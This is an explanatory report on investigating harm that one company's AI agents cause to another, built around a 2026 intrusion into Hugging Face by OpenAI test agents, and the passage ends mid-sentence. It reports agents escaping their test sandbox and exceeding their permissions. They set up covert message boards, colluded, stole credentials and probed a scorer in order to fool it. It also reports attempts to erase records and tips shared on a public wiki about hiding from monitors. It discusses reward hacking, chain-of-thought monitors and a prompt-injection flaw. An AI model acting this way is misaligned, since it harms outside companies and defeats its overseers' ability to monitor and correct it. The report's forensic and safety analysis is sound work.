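# How to investigate harm that one company's AI model causes to another

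## What does an investigation have to establish, and who holds the evidence?

An AI incident investigation reconstructs how an AI system caused harm. When a model misbehaves inside the company that trained it (its developer), that company has most of what it needs to find out why. The investigation is harder when the model harms another company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company could explain the event alone, because Hugging Face had the traces of the break-in and OpenAI had the models.

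In practice, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as a command line or a browser and lets it work through many steps on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI that plans, adapts and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Software called scaffolding connects the model to its tools by passing instructions to the model and carrying out the commands it returns. Scaffolding can also fail. For example, an agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding didn't pass it the error message.

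An agent's transcript records the inputs, tool calls and outputs of one run, along with the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. This text is called the chain of thought, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likens it to "thinking aloud". It is often the best clue to why an agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat appeared openly in its chain of thought. The paper also warns that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, so an investigator has to check it against logs of what the agent did.

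A forensic investigation has to convince people who have reasons to doubt it, whereas an engineer debugging an agent can stop once the fault stops. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) requires findings that can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Investigators therefore have to show that nobody altered the evidence and document its chain of custody (who held each item, when, and what they did to it). They also need a method that someone else can repeat, which is difficult with AI because the same input can lead to a different action the second time, and the developer may have updated or retired the model in the meantime.

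### From what happened to why

Shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, set out the questions a full inquiry should answer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators would first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, including which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards on. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, the condition without which the harm would not have happened. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause. It expects a full inquiry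 to take weeks or months.

An incident may have several root causes at once. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from accident research, and they look for causes in three places. The first is the system as built, such as its training data or standing instructions. The second is the context, such as an ambiguous task, too many permissions, or a web page with hostile text in it. The third, and the closest to the harm, is an error in the run itself, where the agent overlooks or misreads something, makes a bad choice, or carries out its choice incorrectly.

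Their worked example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and had let the data out. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These defects need different repairs, and to tell which one occurred, an investigator would need the model's reasoning text, the intermediate prompts and the design documents for Copilot's defences. The public advisories included none of these.

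### The parties and their evidence

The developer is one of several parties that hold evidence. The deployer, the organisation that was running the model at the time, is another. It is often a customer of the developer, though in the July intrusion OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The harmed company, whose systems, data or business the model damaged, also holds evidence, as do other firms whose products the agents passed through. In July, the agents got out through Artifactory, a software-package service made by JFrog, and used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal as a launch point. Outside evaluators become involved last, usually at the developer's invitation.

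| Party | What it normally holds | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and records, change logs between versions, test results, transcripts of runs on its own servers | Traces inside the harmed company's systems |
| Deployer | Instructions given to the agent, logs of its tool calls, permissions and settings | Weights and training records, unless it is also the developer |
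| Harmed company | Server logs, files the agent left behind, a list of stolen credentials and affected data, its own security settings | The model's identity, instructions and chain of thought |
| Infrastructure suppliers | Account and network records, knowledge of flaws in their own products | The purpose of the activity |
| Outside evaluators | Their own tests and analysis, plus whatever others share | Any evidence of their own at the start |

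Under some contracts, the developer may not keep some of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the developer normally stored neither. Under such an agreement, the deployer may have the only copy of a transcript, if it kept one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by the evidence they can access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training records. Grey-box investigators have logs and other deployment records, but not the model's internals. Black-box investigators see only inputs and outputs. Conclusions generally get weaker in that order, and the evidence that best explains the cause is often the hardest for the harmed company to get.

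At first, Hugging Face had, in a sense, even less than black-box access. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions but did not know which model had produced them. It could see what the agents did on its servers but not the instructions behind those actions. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when they compared their findings. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found both the storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had evidence of only part of the event, and the storage service held some of the evidence that connected the parts.

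### Three ways the harm can arise

Who comes under suspicion depends on how the harm arose. If the model acted against its developer's intent, suspicion falls on the developer's training, test design and containment. OpenAI describes the July intrusion this way, as an unintended by-product of agents trying to solve a security test. The developer also holds most of the evidence, which is uncomfortable when its own work is under suspicion.

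*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes misalignment, where a system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, from a mistake, where it did harm without realising. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough if the model was confusedly trying to speed things up, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way round the filter.

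The bad act alone does not show why the model did it. The essay collects ten alarming cases for which researchers later found benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour stopped once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

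Telling the two apart takes experiments. The essay describes researchers who asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library. The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model found a workaround and left the errors unfixed. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became rarer, as one would expect if the model was avoiding effort. They then let the model choose how broad a review its work would get. A model hiding a shortcut should prefer a narrow review that would miss it, but Kimi never showed that preference. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they conceded that the model might have recognised the test. These experiments require running the model, which a harmed company usually cannot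 do.

A customer can also deliberately use a model to attack a victim. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes an attacker who set high-level goals and left the technical steps to Anthropic's Claude, with OpenAI's Codex in a smaller role. From recovered files, the firm OpenAnalysis counted at least 14 compromised companies. In such a case, the customer is the main suspect and the developer is mainly a witness, although the developer still has to answer for safeguards that did not stop the campaign.

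From the victim's side, misuse and a model acting on its own can look the same. In its first notice, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. Both guesses assumed that a hostile person was behind the agents. The company reported the matter to law enforcement, which was sensible given the evidence it had. OpenAI's records were needed to show that the agents had come out of an internal test and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

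The harmed company's own settings may also have contributed. Hugging Face acknowledged that the intruder got in through two weaknesses in its dataset processing, each of which let a malicious dataset run code. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The Modal customer's application accepted connections without authentication. Weaknesses like these mean that investigators must examine the victim too, which gives it reason to be careful about what it hands over. They don't clear the developer, because they explain how the agents got in but not why they tried.

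Real cases can mix all three patterns or fit none of them well. EchoLeak's hidden instructions, for example, would have come from an outsider, neither the developer nor a customer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want investigators to test for poisoned training data, planted backdoors and a model swapped in the supply chain, and to check whether a model working as designed produced the harmful output without an attack.

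### Four purposes that pull apart

In an investigation, security staff want to stop the harm, researchers want to find its cause, and lawyers want to know who is liable. Everyone else wants to find out quickly whether they are at risk. Work done for one of these purposes can undermine another.

In the July case, for example, OpenAI (2026) "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model that had driven most of the intrusion. This is easy to defend as containment, but OpenAI had also brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study why the agents behaved as they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators could not query the main model, as a reader points out in the LessWrong discussion of the report, and OpenAI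 told them that its own researchers could not either. Neither group could therefore run experiments on it like those done on Kimi.

Rebuilding compromised servers, as both companies did, carries a similar risk because it removes the intruder along with any evidence that nobody has copied first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 73* text requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

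Liability affects what people say more than what machines record. On June 27, less than two weeks before the intrusion began, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents misusing Artifactory during the same kind of security test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. An investigator would want those employees to explain frankly what they saw and why it seemed tolerable, but a lawyer who expects a lawsuit would want them to say as little as possible.

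Informing the public early makes errors more likely. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a first notice on July 16 and a detailed reconstruction on July 27, then corrected the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. On July 30 it also corrected what it had published about third parties. The version quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) makes clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was using, had no part in running the test, which was an important correction for them. But if Hugging Face had published nothing until July 30, its users would have gone two more weeks without its advice to replace their access tokens.

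## What happened when AI agents broke into other companies in 2026, and who investigated?

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted less than a week in July 2026, but OpenAI later traced its origins to that spring. On April 20, an agent in OpenAI's research environment wrote a file to Artifactory, the JFrog service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI has found no earlier file that an agent wrote there.

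### From a missing file to a message board

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. They could now exchange messages through Artifactory, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

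OpenAI's agents were also using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before they broke into the company's servers in July. On May 13, an agent that did have web access searched the site for the same protein file, using an access token that a user had leaked. On May 26, other agents used leaked tokens to create a repository there and set up a relay for web traffic. This activity came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that it is connected to the July intrusion.

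In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 had also recognised the message board. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents knocked Artifactory offline, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They preserved its storage, rebuilt it and told JFrog about the flaw on July 6. The security tests resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered.

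The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but two days later the agents had made another board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the stronger wording "should have".

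### The intrusion, July 9 to 13

By July 8, agents working on ExploitGym had internet access again. On July 9, they took over the customer's application on Modal and used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. OpenAI counts 14 of these credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, which may explain small differences like this.

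Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its credentials. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging, along with a limited amount of private data.

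Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, there were 3,779 on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. The agents spent the first two days mostly on escaping OpenAI's test environment and on reconnaissance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the intruder was inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a route.

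Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13 and contacted Modal to remove them from the customer's application. By then, most of the attackers were already gone. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board had stopped running at once, including every one that Wijk and colleagues identified as a main coordinator. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed these runs, but they don't know what it was. It is therefore hard to say how far the attack would have gone if Hugging Face had had only its own defences to stop it.

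### A victim without a suspect

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise, had caught the break-in. The company had reported it to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists, whom it did not name.

Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models for analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours, where people would usually have needed days. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still attribute the attack only to an unidentified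 "AI agent framework."

OpenAI read the announcement as a Hugging Face customer, and on July 17 it asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents after a July 19 alert about a different attack. Agents had continued to attack OpenAI's internal network after July 13 and had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19, but had no evidence yet of a link to Hugging Face. They discovered the link the next day, when they asked Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials that it had already replaced. Willison, a software developer who built a timeline from OpenAI's later conference talk, highlights this request. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI had apparently not known that its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face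 disclosed the breach.

The activity that set off the alarm was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after July 13, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face investigating the OpenAI server address in its evidence.

Once OpenAI knew, it moved quickly. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had been used for messages. Shutting down the models took longer. On July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

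### How the public account changed

On July 21, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like one it planned to release. A week later, OpenAI described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

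The July statement was accurate about Hugging Face, but it did not rule out that models related to the forthcoming Astra had taken part in other attacks. In its August report, OpenAI disclosed that a different internal model from the same family as Astra had been active in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own network. Agents running on that model had found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI stresses that the model was distinct from Astra and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

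OpenAI also wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is a fair description of the July 19 alert, but it leaves out that Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything connected with it. The July 28 update added that, during the intrusion, the models had also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

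Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on July 27, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The first notice had reported access to limited internal datasets and credentials, and the timeline gave more detail on the access to internal systems and customers' content. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that even if investigators saw no bulk extraction in the logs they reviewed, something may still have left by a route that those logs did not cover.

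In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, that changed the public account more than any of the corrections had. Until then, the public had heard only about a test in July that went wrong. OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using improvised message boards since May and had broken into its own systems before they reached Hugging Face. It also said that it had dealt with one compromise and restarted the tests days before the Hugging Face intrusion. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, published theirs.

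### What each investigator found

| Investigator | Evidence it had | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and its outside specialists | Logs of the attack, its own servers and credentials | The first detection, and a day-by-day reconstruction of about 17,600 actions |
| OpenAI with CrowdStrike | Artifactory's storage, transcripts, training records | Which models were responsible, the warning signs from April onwards, and how the behaviour grew during training |
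| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | How many agents took part, how they organised themselves, and what they wanted from Hugging Face |
| JFrog | Knowledge of Artifactory's design | Confirmation of the flaws, and repairs for its other customers |
| Modal | Records of its own platform | Confirmation that the agents had not got beyond one customer's application |

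To Hugging Face, the attack looked like the work of a single agent. The summary of its timeline, reproduced on Schneier on Security, refers throughout to "the agent". But in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, so only a small minority were on the board. Of those that had been active there for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. A few coordinators handed out assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group.

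The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning text that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had inferred from its own evidence that the intruder was trying to cheat on the test by finding the solutions, and OpenAI wrote much the same on July 21. An ExploitGym task requires an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.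 The agents had also read the benchmark's paper, so they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers.

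Only OpenAI could examine the models' training. Its researchers reviewed past runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This behaviour sometimes earned the agent a reward, which made the agent more likely to repeat it. OpenAI also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

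The two August reports give different figures for how many tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figure works out to 22%, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The lenient scorer may explain the gap, since an agent could pass such a task by another route and OpenAI would record it as solved.

OpenAI also tested whether monitoring would have caught the agents earlier. The monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were remarkably open in their reasoning, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this behaviour after studying the incident, which made the incident easier to catch in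 the test.

Outsiders checked only parts of this. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and to third parties. CrowdStrike was also among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, which did not cover the training history or any check of OpenAI's report. The account of how the behaviour arose in training therefore rests on OpenAI's analysis.

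The suppliers' contributions were narrower but hard to replace. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs, and Willison (2026) found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for a new Artifactory release. Those repairs mattered to every other company that ran Artifactory. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Modal's own platform had not been breached. Modal was vouching for its own product, but OpenAI's investigation reached the same conclusion.

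Another supplier, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, remains anonymous. Its storage service held the files that helped link the two companies' investigations. The agents had found a leaked password for one user's account there. OpenAI reports no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that account.

### The German wiki

The August reports did not cover every incident. On September 4, the Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, published evidence that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits and used the pages to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

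*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* names the four researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd. They were in much the same position as Hugging Face in July. They could read the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them, so they had to make educated guesses, including that the agents belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

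According to Willison's chronology, the edits began on May 24, and a human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up on June 2. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

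OpenAI's technical report lists a file written to Hugging Face on May 26 as the earliest that its agents are confirmed to have put on an external platform, but the wiki posts began two days earlier. The report was about a different incident, and a wiki edit may not count as a file. Still, a reader who relied on that list would have dated the agents' first posts to outside sites too late.

It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. The Nightingale researchers noticed that visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses had come to the wiki shortly before the edits stopped, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down in June. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* instead relays a Reuters account that OpenAI learned of the matter only weeks before September and that executives chose to keep quiet. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had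 pressed them not to talk, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company did not say when it had learned of the wiki. It argued that the incident was misalignment of a kind it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

Within days, the Nightingale researchers added ten more sites to their report, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, nobody has independently confirmed many of them, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company's agents had written the posts. Fortune (2026) reported that the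 researchers thought these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and the Hugging Face attackers did not. If so, OpenAI had more than one group of agents colluding in public that summer, and its investigation of the July break-in might not have led it to the others.

### Incidents at other developers and testers

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six relevant ones, or about one in 23,500, which it grouped into three incidents. The rate surely varies between models and tests, but at that rate an experiment with tens of thousands of agents, like the one OpenAI started on July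 7, would produce about one such run. A developer that checks only a small sample of its transcripts would probably miss it.

Organisations that test other companies' models have also had to explain their conduct. Irregular gave its own account, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave one in an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, which suggests that the behaviour is not specific to OpenAI's training. When an outside tester runs the model, the tester is the deployer, so an investigator needs three organisations to cooperate, rather than mainly two as in the July case.

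## What evidence must be preserved, by whom and how quickly?

By July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were investigating the same event, some of the evidence had already been lost. The agents' containers, the sealed-off environments they worked in, had been resetting, which deleted parts of the transcripts. Most of the agents on the message board had stopped running eight days earlier, and their working memory was lost when they stopped.

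Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish first. RFC 3227, an internet guideline, gives the usual sequence, from a processor's working memory to archived backups. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a separate nine-layer order for AI systems, because there the evidence comes from the stages of running and training a model and decays at very different speeds.

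| Evidence, most fleeting first | What it can show | How long it lasts | Who can save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations, held on specialised chips | What the model was computing as it chose an action | Until the next request, or less | Whoever runs the chips |
| Context window: all the text the model had in front of it | Whether an instruction, a hostile web page or another agent prompted the act | Until the request ends, unless software stores it | Developer or deployer |
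| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | What the agent sent and what came back | Only while it passes | Each company at its own end, if it was already recording |
| Host memory | Running programs, encryption keys, the unsaved state of the agent software | Until the program or machine stops | Whoever runs the machine |
| Serving logs | Which model version answered, when and with what settings | As long as the retention setting allows | Developer or deployer |
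| Retrieval store: documents that software looks up for the model | What the agent could have read | Until someone edits or re-indexes it | Usually the deployer |
| Agent traces and stored memory | The sequence of actions | Indefinitely, if the software records them | Usually the deployer |
| Weights and checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) | Whether the same model does it again under test | Years | Developer |
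| Training data and records | Why the model acquired the behaviour | Years | Developer |

The memory in the top row can rarely be recovered because chips constantly overwrite it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect recovery only where someone set up recording before the incident. The context window matters more in practice. Software can save its text as it passes through, but the text is usually lost if nobody arranged this in advance. Outsiders lacked the context window, among other evidence, in the EchoLeak case.

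The ranking is a guide to what to collect first, but it won't hold in every case. Agent traces rank seventh, yet in July parts of them disappeared while the agents were still running. The list also omits staff records. To understand why on-call staff let the tests continue on June 27, an investigator would need their chat messages, alert tickets and shift notes, which companies also routinely delete.

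### Gaps in the July evidence

OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20. The copy held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million were the agents' messages or fragments of files they had shared. By July 19, agents had administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory, so they could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues looked for signs of tampering and found agents trying to delete messages, but none succeeding. They think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, though they had no transcripts from July 19.

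The exposure may also have lasted longer than one day. According to OpenAI, on July 13, a week before the copy, agents stole the key that signs Artifactory's administrator passes. OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion, so it had no reason to make a special copy that day. A routine daily snapshot, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have closed most of that gap.

OpenAI did better at preserving the board that agents had used until early July. The rebuild erased it from the live system, but responders had already saved the old storage, so a copy of the messages should survive. OpenAI could later date the first file an agent wrote there to April 20, which suggests that the copy exists. The outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Between June 26 and July 6, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

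The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers therefore looked for points where a transcript showed the time, for example because an agent had run a command that prints the date, and spaced the actions between those points evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known timestamps one by one and tried to predict each. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes of the true time.

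Known times tend to bunch together, which makes them easier to estimate, so this test tends to overstate the accuracy of the other estimates. The largest error was about nine hours. Still, OpenAI's chronology agrees with the researchers' where the two overlap. OpenAI puts the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on July 10, and the researchers put it at around 09:40. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not to tell reliably which of two agents acted first when their actions were seconds apart.

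The container resets left a different kind of gap in the record. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. To measure the loss, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and could attribute another six to an agent in their collection. They estimate that resets destroyed 3–4% of these agents' activity and that, after also accounting for transcripts that were cut off early, they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. That is plenty for describing how the agents behaved, but it is weak support for any claim that something never happened, particularly since some agents were trying to trigger resets to clean their records.

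Hugging Face's evidence could more easily have been lost. Its timeline of the attack, quoted on Schneier on Security, is based largely on logs that the agents left on the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while it was shutting the intrusion down. If Modal or its customer had deleted the application, most of the reconstruction might have been impossible. The agents had full control of that environment, so the logs alone would not convince a sceptic. They are credible because Hugging Face could match them to its own platform logs, which came from different machines.

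HiddenLayer, a security company that nobody had asked for help, also had a copy of some evidence. Its monitoring software had automatically catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories that the agents used for storage, according to its report *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The software listed 544 files and retrieved 510, with upload times covering about eight and a half hours. The last upload came at 01:38 UTC on July 12, minutes after the transcripts show many of the agents stopping at once. The two records were made separately, so their agreement is useful corroboration, though the repositories held only a small part of the activity. HiddenLayer concedes that studying the files cannot prove where they came from, and it bases its confidence on having collected them itself.

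### Notices, snapshots and hashes

A company that needs another company's evidence has to ask for it quickly. A useful preservation notice specifies the time window, the network addresses, accounts and file names involved, and the kinds of record to keep. Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on electronic evidence, notes that a US company may have a legal duty to preserve agent logs once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a company lost records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records can't be restored or replaced. The court generally has to find that the loss hurt the other side, and it can impose the harshest sanctions only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A company that left automatic deletion running after a written notice would struggle to show that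 it took reasonable steps.

In July, Hugging Face did not yet know who the developer was, so it could write only to suppliers such as Modal. A company that asks a supplier to remove an intruder should also ask the supplier to copy the environment first.

The deadline for preserving evidence depends on how soon companies delete their records. Suppose a developer keeps transcripts for 30 days, which was Anthropic's default in 2025. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20, 11 days after the campaign against Hugging Face began, so those transcripts would still have existed. On the German wiki, the agents' edits began on May 24, and the Nightingale researchers published on September 4, 103 days later. By then, a 30-day schedule would have deleted all the transcripts, including those from the short burst in early July. The harmed company's logs expire too, and it may not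 know that it needs them. Robinson notes that Anthropic had managed to contact two affected organisations, and neither had noticed its models' activity.

Stopping deletion protects records already in storage, but anything that keeps changing, such as a retrieval store or a running machine, needs a snapshot, a copy fixed at a known moment. Responders can often pause a virtual machine and save its memory and disk, but shutting it down discards the memory. They should keep encrypted files even if they can't read them, because the key may be in saved memory or in the other company's evidence. HiddenLayer could not read a significant portion of what it collected, while Hugging Face, which had more of the surrounding material, deciphered most of the agents' encrypted payloads.

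A company that has made a copy needs to be able to show later that nobody has changed it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is an email or a terabyte of weights. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

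Two companies can exchange hashes before they are ready to exchange files. The developer might send the hash of its transcripts on the first day and the transcripts a month later. The harmed company then computes the hash itself, and a match shows that the transcripts are identical to the ones the developer originally hashed. Short or predictable records need a random value added before hashing. Otherwise the recipient could work out a hashed email address, for example, by hashing every address on a list and comparing the results.

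A matching hash does not show that a file was complete or truthful when someone hashed it, who created it, or what happened to it beforehand. A hash of the message-board copy, taken on July 20, could show that nobody had changed the copy since then, but it would be no help in detecting an edit made on July 19. A chain of hashes can narrow that gap. The logging software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

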